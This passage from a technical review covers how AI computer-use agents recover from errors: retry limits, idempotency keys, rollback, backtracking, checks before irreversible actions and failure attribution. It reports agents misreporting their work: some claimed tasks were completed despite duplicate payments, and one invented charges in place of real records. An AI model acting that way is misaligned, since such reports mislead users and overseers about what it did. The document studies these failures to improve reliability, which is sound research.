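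On AppWorld, the controller inserted a prerequisite in 34% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and the task difficulty, and returned to a parent goal in 4% to 27%. If the model's judgements were right, plans more often lacked a step than contained a wrong one.

With Qwen3.5-9B, the loop's extra calls doubled the tokens per run on the harder AppWorld tasks, but the cost per solved task fell by 44% because the agent solved many more tasks. On ScienceWorld, the cost per solved task rose by 71%.

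These results may not fully carry over to graphical interfaces. A failed call in AppWorld returns an error message that often includes the cause, but a missed click leaves the screen unchanged. On a graphical interface, one of the step checks would have to detect a failure before the loop could respond to it.

### Repairing one block of a program

Some agents write a program for the whole task instead of choosing one action at a time. Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) build such an agent for websites in *ACTIONENGINE*. A crawler first explores the site and maps its page types, the actions available on each and where each action leads. Given a task, a model uses the map to write a Python program, usually in a single call. Software then fills in the exact clicks and runs the program.

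The program runs in small blocks, with every click in its own block, so an error can be traced to one block. A component called the Patcher repairs that block and resumes the run from there. If the code is faulty, the Patcher edits it using the error trace. If a click times out because the page has changed, the Patcher looks at the live page and finds the control again. It rewrites a larger part of the program only if the plan is wrong.

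Suppose a software update renames "New refund" to "Issue refund". The Patcher can repair that one click and keep the customer and invoice the agent has already found. It also corrects the map, so the next refund won't fail for the same reason. An amount entered in the wrong field is harder to catch, because it raises no error unless the program checks for it.

On 655 tasks on imitation websites, ActionEngine succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Claude Code using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. ActionEngine took 27 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Claude Code. But Zhong and colleagues switched the Patcher off for this test, so none of these successes involved a repair during the run.

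The Patcher made its corrections before the test, in a warm-up with one practice task for each type of task in the benchmark. With the crawler's original map, the agent succeeded on 73.1% of the test tasks, so the corrections added 18 percentage points. Many of them were simple. On the shop administration site, for instance, the Patcher replaced faulty descriptions of where controls were and added waits after actions that update the page slowly. This is good evidence that remembering repairs helps, at least on familiar types of task, but not that repairing a run in progress does.

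### How repairs go wrong

An agent may repair the damage and then make the same mistake again. If it has misread invoice 4417 as 4471, it can clear the form and type 4471 a second time. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests this with 72 retries of a puzzle about unscrewing bolts. GPT-5.6 models that had failed the puzzle started again from the same fresh board with no record of the failed attempt, its full history or a summary they had written. The histories and summaries changed the behaviour they were aimed at far more than they changed the number of puzzles solved.

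A repair can also fix the visible symptom and leave the cause in place. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, restored each one at several points after the decisive mistake, and had the same agent try to complete the task from there. In one example, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong and the real charges unknown.

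When the mistake was in a different application from the one on the screen, the agents went back to that application in only 33% of runs. In the rest, they worked on the later documents, and none of those runs succeeded. When told where the mistake was, the agents went back in 93% of runs, but only 9% of all runs succeeded. This success rate is low partly because the weaker agents complete few of these tasks even from a clean start.

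Misdiagnosis also hinders recovery. For the three strongest agents, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the recovery rate was 18% without help. It rose to 24% when they were told that an earlier step was wrong, and to 37% when they were also told which step it was and what kind of error they had made.

Hints made no difference to simple slips such as missed clicks and typing errors. When agents took over immediately after the mistake, they recovered from 33 slips without a hint and 33 with either hint. Hu and colleagues conclude that agents fix a slip either immediately or not at all. Slips caused only 19% of the failures, while misreadings, poor plans and stopping at the wrong time caused most of the rest. The 19% figure understates how often simple repairs matter, because slips that an agent had already corrected didn't count as causes of failure.

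Even a correct repair may not last. Dokme and colleagues gave agents repair instructions for mistakes in one set of function-calling tasks. The open-weight models corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in ten of them. Across all the environments, the best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. When the agent was serving a user, full recovery also required telling the user about the error. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors in the test could not be undone with the available functions.

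Repairs also use up steps that the rest of the task needs. About a quarter of the failures that Hu and colleagues studied came from stopping too early or repeating actions until the budget ran out. These failures accounted for only two of the 86 immediate recoveries, even when the agent knew where it had gone wrong. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) cap the number of steps an agent may spend returning to an earlier state, and find that a poor recovery attempt can itself derail the run.

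### Retry limits

The simplest protection is a limit on retries. Its value comes from what each failed attempt reveals about the cause. Suppose a share $w$ of failures are temporary, and each retry then works with probability $s$. The remaining failures have a lasting cause, such as an expired session, and no retry will work. If all earlier retries have failed, the chance that retry number $n$ works is

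$$P_n = \frac{w\,s\,(1-s)^{n-1}}{w\,(1-s)^{n-1} + 1 - w}.$$

With $w = 0.7$ and $s = 0.8$, the first retry works 56% of the time, the second 25% and the third 7%. By then the cause is almost certainly lasting, and the agent should try a different kind of repair. The values of $w$ and $s$ are illustrative, but the chance of success falls with every failed retry whenever some causes are temporary and others are lasting.

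The Verify–Backtrack Loop follows this logic by triggering a diagnosis after two failures. It also limits each goal to eight retries after a diagnosis of a temporary fault, four added prerequisites (one for the user's instruction itself) and three returns. The stack can hold up to six goals, and the total number of steps is capped. Together these limits guarantee that the run ends.

These limits can still be too high. If the model keeps diagnosing a temporary fault, each diagnosis allows two more failures, and the controller gives up on the goal only after 18. That is nearly half of the 40-step budget on AppWorld's easier tasks. Counting failures by goal does, however, catch an agent that clicks a few pixels further left each time, which counting identical actions would miss.

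The right retry limit depends on the action. The agent can safely click "New refund" two or three times, but after Submit times out, it should check the ledger before retrying.

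## Undoing and repeating actions that have side effects

Before repairing a failed step, an agent needs to know what repeating the action would do, and whether anything can take the action back.

### Four kinds of action

Write $a(s)$ for the situation, including its hidden state, that results when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$.

| Kind of action | Definition | Example in the accounts system |
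|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | $a(a(s)) = a(s)$, so repeating it has no further effect | Replacing whatever is in the Amount field with "120.00" |
| Reversible | Some later actions $b$ give $b(a(s)) = s$ | Ticking a box on a form that is still unsubmitted |
| Compensable | Nothing restores $s$ exactly, but later actions can reach a state the user accepts | Recording a refund that a correcting entry can cancel, though both entries stay in the ledger |
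| Irreversible | No available action does either, or the cost is prohibitive | Emailing the customer's bank details to a stranger |

The last three definitions follow *Revisable by Design* (2026), which takes them from database research. The paper uses "idempotent" more narrowly, for actions that change nothing, such as reading a page. The test for reversibility is also the classical one in automated planning, according to *POLAR* (2026).

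Idempotence and reversibility are independent. Deleting an archive is idempotent, since a second deletion finds nothing to delete, but it may be irreversible. Clicking a checkbox is reversible but not idempotent, because the second click undoes the first. Idempotence can also depend on how the agent performs an action. If it types "120.00" without clearing the field first, repeating the action produces "120.00120.00".

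An action can become harder or impossible to undo as time passes. A clerk may be able to cancel a refund while it waits in a queue, but once the bank has paid it, getting the money back depends on the customer. *Task-State Governance* classifies a completed financial settlement as irreversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's bank details. An audit log with the old account number meets the first condition, but the agent may lack permission to restore it, and a payment may already have gone to the wrong account.

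Classifying real actions is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 functions that agents can call, on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI suggestions. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter, often because of different assumptions about who might see the change or who could repair it. A label based only on an action's name, such as "close tab", can't account for either.

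### When Submit times out

After a timeout, the agent can't tell from the error page whether the server has recorded the refund, and the server may still be processing the request.

Suppose that in half of such timeouts the request never arrived, in 40% the server has recorded the refund, and in 10% it is still processing it. An agent that clicks again pays the customer twice half of the time, and one that gives up leaves the customer unpaid half of the time. If the agent checks the ledger first, it finds the refund in 40% of cases and can stop. If the refund isn't there, there is still a one-in-six chance that the server is processing it. Clicking again only in those cases cuts double payments from 50% of all timeouts to 10%, which is still too high for payments.

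A careful agent would proceed like this:

1. It leaves the error page alone, since reloading the page can make the browser send the form again.
2. It opens the ledger in another tab and looks for refunds on invoice 4417. It needs to know how many there were before it clicked, because an earlier refund of 120.00 may have been legitimate.
3. If there is a new entry, the refund has gone through and the agent continues with its plan.
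4. If there is none, it waits and looks again. It submits again only if it knows that the old request can no longer take effect or that the system ignores duplicates. Otherwise it tells a person that the outcome is unknown.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and the like. The agents called functions instead of operating a screen, so looking up a record was easier than it would be for a GUI agent. The table shows how often the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carried out an action twice:

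| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice, with no error | 74% |

Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs with a lost confirmation and 47% of runs with a misleading error. Strong models have evidently learned to check for a record of the action before retrying, which prevents duplicates whenever that record is already available.

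Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a request still in progress. While the request is on its way, the agent can read only what it would read if the request had been lost. An agent that always finishes the task within some time $T$ after a lost request must resend the request, so it will also resend one that is merely slow. If the records take a time $\lambda$ to show a change, any original request that takes effect more than $T + \lambda$ after the timeout produces a duplicate.

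Waiting before a retry helps if the agent knows how long a request can take. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a program that held back each retry for two minutes and then checked the record got 99% of runs exactly right, compared with 43% for a one-minute wait. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. When agents decided for themselves how long to wait, all 123 that paused for at least a minute before resending a slow request still duplicated it, mostly because they had waited for the records to catch up rather than for the request to finish.

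The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software sends with a request. The service acts only once on each key, however many copies of the request arrive. When Li added keys to every action that could do harm if repeated, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

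A GUI agent usually can't add an idempotency key, but some web forms contain a one-time code that serves the same purpose. The agent can then safely click Submit again on the original page, but filling in a fresh form is unsafe because it has a new code. An accounts system may also make refunds idempotent by allowing only one per invoice, as Li's billing service does. Many businesses refund an invoice in parts, so an agent shouldn't assume this limit exists.

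Access to a record can make duplicate actions more likely if the agent trusts the record too much. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the repeatable actions they could check, compared with 13% of the actions they had no way to check. When they had a record, they looked, found nothing and tried again, whereas without one they usually asked the simulated operator, who knew the answer.

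Harnesses can cause double submissions too. When Li's software automatically retried failed requests before the model saw the error, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so users would seldom have learned of the duplicate from them. These agents had been told to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases where checking the record would have prevented them.

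### Five ways of going back

An agent that has made an unwanted change may try to return to an earlier state, but few systems help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works.

| Method | What it can bring back | What it fails to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Undo in the application | Recent edits in that document or field | Submitted forms, sent messages and changes in other applications |
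| Browser back | The previous page | Server records, and sometimes text typed into the page |
| Reset and replay | The state after any chosen step, on a machine that allows a reset | Anything outside that machine |
| Machine snapshot | Everything on the machine, including hidden state | Remote records, and any work done since the snapshot |
| Steering back with ordinary clicks | Changes that the agent notices and has the controls to reverse | Changes that it overlooks or has no permission to reverse |

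An application's undo command and the browser's Back button are quick to use and enough to fix many slips. If the agent has typed the amount over the invoice number, Ctrl+Z may restore the invoice number. Pressing Back after successfully submitting a refund shows the form again, which can make the refund look undone even though it is still in the ledger.

Resetting and replaying means starting from a clean machine and repeating the saved actions up to the step before the mistake. To undo step 200, the agent has to repeat 199 steps, and the same clicks don't always give the same result. While preparing their recovery experiments, Bang and colleagues replayed action sequences that had completed a task, and only 64% of their cases succeeded in three replays in a row.

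Replay is also dangerous on a live system. If the saved sequence includes the click that submits a refund, replaying it gives the customer a second refund. Restoring a snapshot can cause the same mistake if it also wipes the agent's history, because the agent then has no record of having submitted the form and may submit it again. The harness should therefore keep its log of committed actions outside the state it restores.

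Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then let someone else change a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged because it could not determine which version to keep.

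The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and deleting the table restored the database to exactly its original state but lost the user's row. When other people are using the system, the agent should therefore remove its own change and keep theirs rather than try to restore the original state.

How much an agent can restore by undoing an action can depend on details it has no reason to know about. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi used different automation methods for the three browsers, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference.

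Once an action has reached a server, an agent can often only compensate for it with another action. *POLAR* describes systems that prepare a compensating action for each step of a workflow and, after a failure, run these in reverse order. An agent that has recorded a refund and emailed the customer about it would first send a correction and then cancel the refund, but the original email would remain in the customer's inbox. *Task-State Governance* therefore has the agent's software show the user, before any rollback, which steps it can restore and which effects will remain.

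### Going back one step or several

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent trained to undo single steps. After each action, a program checks that the action was valid and that the page changed, and a model judges whether the new page helps with the task. If either check fails, another model looks at the result and proposes a different action to take from the previous page.

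On Mobile3M, a collection of recorded phone tasks, this raised the success rate from 48.5% to 54.1% but roughly halved the agent's speed. In 1,000 steps, the agent took about 195 wrong actions. The checks caught 85 of these, and the agent corrected 24. The checks also flagged 28 good actions, and the agent spoiled 8 of them, leaving a net gain of 16 steps in 1,000. More than a quarter of the needless repairs did damage, compared with the tenth assumed in the earlier 50-step example.

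Going back had no side effects in this experiment. The Mobile3M dataset already contained the recorded result of every available action on each page, so the agent could return by choosing another branch of the recording. A live app might have saved a draft or sent a message before the agent went back.

Wu and colleagues also tried marking the intended action on the old page instead of showing the page that followed it. This raised success by only 0.7 points over having no backtracking, so nearly all of the benefit came from seeing the real outcome. But an agent can see the real outcome of clicking Submit only after the click, when it is too late to avoid the side effects.

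An agent often notices a mistake only several steps after making it. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *BEAP-Agent*, therefore let a desktop agent go back any number of steps. They treat the task as a depth-first search, in which the agent follows one path as far as it leads and, at a dead end, returns to the nearest earlier page with something left to try:

1. A planner divides the task into subtasks, and an executor carries them out.
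2. After each action, a tracker updates the plan and decides whether to continue, finish, give up or go back.
3. To go back, the executor uses its history to work out which clicks lead to the earlier page.
4. The tracker checks whether the return has succeeded. If it has, the planner makes a new plan that avoids the failed path. If not, the agent tries again.

Unlike the goal stack of the Verify–Backtrack Loop, this changes the application as well as the plan. The planner revises all unfinished subtasks after each return, so the repair isn't purely local.

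With GPT-4o and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld's tasks when it could go back and 26.3% when it couldn't. The difference is about seven tasks, although the agent tried to go back in roughly 130. About two thirds of the attempts reached a valid state, after 2.7 steps on average. Some tasks were presumably too hard for these models from any starting point. The method also defines a state as a page, so returning to the right page counts as a success even if the agent has left a stray record on the server.

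### ReTRACE: has the agent really gone back?

Bang and colleagues designed a stricter test, called ReTRACE, for agents that return to an earlier state by themselves. Two states count as the same if the same later actions lead to the same results from both. Comparing whole states after every action is impractical, so ReTRACE replays all the original later actions from the restored state and then runs the benchmark's own test of the finished task. The restored screenshot must also match the original with a similarity score of at least 0.99.

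Suppose the agent returns to a refund form that looks empty, but the agent has left behind a saved draft that will add a second line to the refund. The screenshots match, but replaying the original typing and the click on Submit records the wrong total, and the task fails its test. The replay can still miss hidden damage, because the benchmark's test checks only what its designers thought of. For example, the recovery passes if the agent has changed the customer's phone number and the test doesn't check it.

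Human ratings gave the test some support. When the screenshot comparison and the replay gave different results and the raters agreed with each other, requiring both matched the raters' verdict 81% of the time. But in a sample of 50 cases where ReTRACE and GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave different verdicts, the raters sided with ReTRACE only 54% of the time, which is no clear advantage.

The experiments used five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-9B, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The last two are open models with extensive training as GUI agents. The researchers prepared each case as follows:

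1. They collected runs in which the model had completed a task on OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, and kept those that could be replayed reliably.
2. They replayed a run up to some intermediate step, which became the target.
3. They told the same model to go astray on purpose, usually for one step and in a harder version for five.
4. The model then had up to one, three or ten steps to return.

In one version of the test, models just continued with their task, and they rarely went back to the target state. In the other, they received an explicit instruction to restore that state, with a screenshot of it. With the instruction, recovery success, meaning the share of states restored rather than tasks completed, was 17.86 percentage points higher on average across the two benchmarks.

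The low rates without an instruction may understate how often models repair their errors, because a model that fixes its mistake while carrying on with the task never returns to the old state and so fails this test. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 27% of cases when it had at most two steps and in only 6% when it had ten. With more steps, it had probably moved further ahead with the task.

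The three general models gained the most from the instruction. EvoCUA-32B restored under 5% of the one-step cases on OSWorld, even with the instruction and under several settings. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. This is plausible, but the test included only two specialised models, and the other, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, restored 27% to 32% of the same cases.

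#### Does going back help to finish the task?

In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues measured how much perfect recovery would help. They took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and had another model identify the step where each run went wrong. They rebuilt an earlier state by resetting the machine and replaying the saved actions, then let the agent continue from there up to five times. They compared three starting points (the step just before the error, a random earlier step and one chosen by a model) with a full reset.

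All three beat the full reset. Their lead was clearest when the agent had only one or a few attempts and shrank with more attempts, because repeated restarts also succeed eventually. So keeping the good part of a run makes better use of a few retries. However, the experimenters did the restoring, on a machine they could reset, and in a live accounts system the agent would have to do this itself.

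When agents had to restore states themselves during ordinary tasks, the effect was small and mixed. A detector watched for errors, and the agent then had up to ten steps to return. The table shows success on OSWorld, with the reported spread over two runs:

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
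| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that accurate recovery helps and weak recovery does harm. The direction of the changes is consistent with this, since the two models whose performance fell were worse at restoring states. But two runs can't establish differences of this size. If the spreads are standard deviations, every change in the table is at most about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could have produced any of them.

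The best evidence for a gain comes from another set of tests with Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs each. When the model received the history up to the target state, success rose from 39.4% to 44.3%, well beyond the reported spread. But this was the best of four variants, and the other three gained between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

A failed return to an earlier state can do harm if the agent doesn't notice the failure and acts as if it had succeeded. In one run, the agent was meant to be back at an open font menu, but a terminal window covered the screen, and the agent scrolled for the font anyway. Agents therefore need to check a return like any other step.

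Successfully returning to an earlier state isn't enough either if the agent then makes the same choice again. EvoCUA-32B normally gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers had to add randomness to its choices. BEAP-Agent keeps a record of failed paths to avoid repeating them.

### Checking before an irreversible action

None of these methods helps after the agent has sent money or private data to the wrong person. A check after the step can only detect the harm, so such actions have to be checked before they are carried out. This is harder because the checker has to predict what the action will do.

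VeriSafe Agent, which Lee, Lee and colleagues describe in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, reduces the guesswork by turning the user's instruction into logical rules. Each rule lists the conditions that must hold before the agent may do something. In this notation, the refund might look like this:

$$\text{Form}(\text{invoice}=4417,\ \text{amount}=120.00) \land \text{Ledger}(\text{refunds}=0) \rightarrow \text{Submit}$$

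$$\text{Submit} \land \text{Result}(\text{recorded}=\text{true}) \rightarrow \text{Done}$$

The system works in four stages:

1. The app's developers declare which facts matter, such as the invoice number and the amount, and which buttons change them.
2. GPT-4o writes the rules from the user's instruction. A program checks their syntax. Another model translates them back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the instruction.
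3. When the agent clicks a button, code inside the app intercepts the click and returns the values that it would set, before anything happens.
4. A program compares these values with the rules. For an ordinary action, a mismatch produces a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the action. For a critical action such as Submit, the program blocks the click until every condition holds, and tells the agent which ones are missing.

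If "120.00" is in the Invoice number field, the first rule blocks Submit. It also makes the agent check the ledger, because unobserved facts count as false. The rule helps less after a timeout, because the agent may still have the zero stored from its earlier check, and even a new check can miss a request that is still in progress.

Lee and colleagues tested the checks on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps. In half of them, the recorded actions matched the instruction. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions were wrong. The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict:

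| Method | 250 simpler cases | 50 harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges each action beforehand | 80.4% | 68% |
| A model judges each action afterwards | 94.8% | 76% |
| Logical rules | 95.6% | 88% |
| Logical rules, with a store of relevant conditions | 99.2% | 94% |

On the simpler cases, a model that could see the result of an action did about as well as the basic rules, but it would have judged too late to stop a payment. On the harder cases, the model that judged beforehand raised false alarms on 60% of the correct runs. The rules were right in 94.3% of all 300 cases, or 98.3% with the store. The higher figure depends on the system already having a list of suitable conditions for the instruction.

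The feedback also helped an agent using GPT-4o finish more tasks. Of 25 hard tasks, it completed 10 without feedback, 19 with feedback from the rules and 23 when the rules also drew on the store. Feedback from the models that judged each action did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed. Much of the gain from the rules may have come from telling the agent in advance which conditions it had to meet, rather than from blocking mistakes. In one task, the agent kept switching an upvote on and off until it received feedback that the vote was already in place.

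The method depends on support that a GUI agent seldom has. App developers must add five to ten lines of code for each kind of fact. The tested apps had no such code, so the researchers labelled their screens by hand. The agent must also mark which actions are critical, and an unmarked Submit action gets only a warning. The rules are sometimes wrong, and a single wrong condition can stop a task that would have succeeded.

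Text comparison is another weak point. To accept "Jan 01" for "January 1st", the system treats two pieces of text as equal if a language model rates them as similar enough. Invoice numbers 4417 and 4471 might well pass as the same if the developer declares them as text. Declaring them as numbers avoids this.

Even without the developers' help, a harness can do some checking on an ordinary web form. Just before the agent clicks Submit, the harness can read the fields from the document object model and compare them with values the user has confirmed.

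Asking a person before every risky action is simpler but quickly becomes a burden. Waghmare and Sufi applied this policy to recorded function-calling runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It would have required approval at least once in 85% of the successful harmless runs. A clerk who has to approve nearly every refund may soon stop reading the details, so it makes sense for a program to compare the invoice and the amount first and call the clerk only when something doesn't match or the outcome is unknown.

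## Local repair or a new plan: the argument examined

The argument for repairing a failure where it happened, instead of discarding the plan, rests on four premises:

1. Most failures affect a single step or subgoal.
2. The agent can locate the failing step.
3. The rest of the plan is still valid.
4. A repair costs less than a new plan.

The first three make a local repair possible, and the fourth makes it preferable. All four plainly hold when a click on "New refund" misses. They are less certain to hold when the agent finds a wrong amount in the ledger and has to work out which of forty earlier steps put it there.

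### Are most failures local?

OSWorld scores only the final result, so a run that fails at the first subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth. To distinguish such runs, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. Human annotators labelled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol then applied the same labels to runs by 14 models, including its own. The table shows five of these models, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

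| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 85.5% | 9.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 86.5% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 78.9% | 4.9 | 8.2 |
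| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 49.7% | 21.2 | 64.3 |

The four stronger models made no progress on between a tenth and a fifth of their steps, yet they completed most subgoals, so they evidently recover from most local problems on their own. They had more difficulty with dragging than with clicking. For Opus 5, 89% of clicks made progress, but only 74% of drags and pointer movements did.

The figures also give a rough idea of how far failed runs got. In the tasks it failed, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals, and Opus 5 missed about 60%. These estimates assume that failed tasks have the usual number of subgoals and that subgoals the agent never reached count as missed. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so a single failure can block everything after it, and a run that missed most of its subgoals may still have failed because of a local error.

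Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked directly for the causes of failure in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 runs, the agent had produced an acceptable result that the scoring program rejected. Seven more runs had broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery level on a machine that reported no battery. Five runs were unclear. For the remaining 122, two models and two groups of human reviewers looked for the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful. The humans reviewed every case on which the models disagreed.

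| Earliest decisive failure | Runs | What a repair would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | The step or subgoal |
| Missed target, invalid tool call or forgotten context | 17 | Usually the step |
| Stopping too early, or a missed or wrong check | 12 | Usually the current subgoal |
| Going round in circles without finding another approach | 20 | The plan |
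| Breaking a requirement of the task | 18 | Usually the plan |
| Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | The plan |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | Unclear |

Verification and feedback problems made up 39% of the failures and planning problems 35%, while clicking and other execution errors made up only 14%. By the rough sorting in the right-hand column, 53% of the failures were local, which is only a slim majority.

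Even that figure depends on a difficult distinction. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent can't find an alternative, and as a feedback failure if its plan is workable but it doesn't detect that nothing is happening. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results". They count this as a feedback failure, but even if the agent had detected the problem, it would still have needed a different search. The two models agreed only moderately on these diagnoses (kappa 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

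Defenders of local repair can reply that this audit, like Hu and colleagues' study of failed runs, leaves out slips that the agent corrected. That makes the first premise much stronger for individual steps than for failed runs. But for the same reason, as agents get better at fixing slips, bad plans will probably cause a growing share of their remaining failures.

*Plover* provides more direct support. In it, an expert helped an agent with 26 OSWorld-Verified tasks that it had failed or only partly completed. The expert intervened about twice per task, by writing a sentence or two of guidance, marking a place on the screenshot or editing the plan. The agent then completed 17 of the tasks and partly completed six. However, the study did not compare this help with simply trying again. The 26 tasks came from a set of 38 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed, and the agent completed the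 other 12 without help, so it might also have completed some of the 17 on another attempt. The expert also found the errors, which the second premise assigns to the agent.

### Finding the failing step

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step where the error responsible for the failure first enters the run. If the agent opens invoice 4471 instead of 4417 at step 4 and submits the refund at step 30, the decisive error is at step 4. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also requires that the run could have succeeded without this error.

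A failed run may have no single step that caused the failure. Suppose the agent opens the wrong invoice and later ignores a confirmation page that shows the wrong customer's name. Avoiding either mistake would have saved the run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore looks for a set of steps that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected.

Models are not good at locating the failing step in a run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark called Who&When that tested three ways of searching a failed run: reading it all at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving the part under suspicion. Even frontier models did poorly. Newer methods score each step and select the one with the worst score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tests this approach on 184 failed runs with expert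 labels, which are expensive to collect.

For GUI agents, *OSWorld-Pro* shows that models can identify a failed subgoal much more reliably than an unproductive step. Wang and colleagues compared the labels from their best model judge with those of the human annotators, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels:

| Judgement | Best model judge | Independent human reviewers |
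|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step aims at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge correctly identified the final status of 94.1% of subgoals and cost about 80 cents per run. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 91.2% right for about 5 cents. Both judged complete runs, whereas an agent in the middle of a task doesn't yet know what its most recent steps will lead to.

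An agent that checks every step often doesn't need failure attribution, because the failing step is the one it has just taken. Attribution becomes a problem when a failure shows up late, but even then the agent can redo the affected subgoal without knowing which click went wrong. Planning researchers have long used the structure of a plan in this way. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) studies plans that divide a task into subtasks and the subtasks into actions, so that a repair method can trace a disruption to one part of the hierarchy. One method, IPyHOPPER, replaces the smallest subtask that contains the failed action. If that doesn't work, it moves up a level and replaces a larger part.

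This reply only partly supports the second premise. When Hu and colleagues told the strongest agents in their study which step was wrong and what kind of error they had made, the recovery rate doubled but reached only 37%.

### Does the rest of the plan still hold?

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a way to estimate how much of a plan a failure puts in doubt. When an action fails, the agent has to recheck that action and every later one that relies on it, directly or indirectly. Let $n$ be the number of actions in the plan and $R$ the number of pairs in which one action relies on the other. If each action is equally likely to fail, the expected number to recheck is

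$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{R}{n}.$$

Each of the refund's five subgoals relies on all the earlier ones, so a failure at one puts that subgoal and all later ones in doubt. On average, that is three of the five. In a chain of nine subgoals, the average is five. If the nine subgoals are instead divided equally among three unrelated refunds, the average is only two, so a plan made of separate parts is easier to repair.

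An agent may have to recheck a subgoal without having to change it. If the "New refund" button stops working but a menu opens the same form, every later step still applies. Tewari therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit. The estimate is close to the true value when nothing can replace the failed result, for instance because a colleague has cancelled the invoice.

The tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* average 9.2 subgoals in sequence, which makes them look fragile. But Wang and colleagues left out tasks whose subgoals did not depend on one another, so the benchmark can't show how common such chains are in ordinary office work.

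Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested how much of a plan survives a disruption, using travel itineraries instead of graphical interfaces. They took valid itineraries and made a flight, a hotel or an attraction unavailable, or several of them at once. Three kinds of system then tried to produce a valid trip:

- **New plan:** a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
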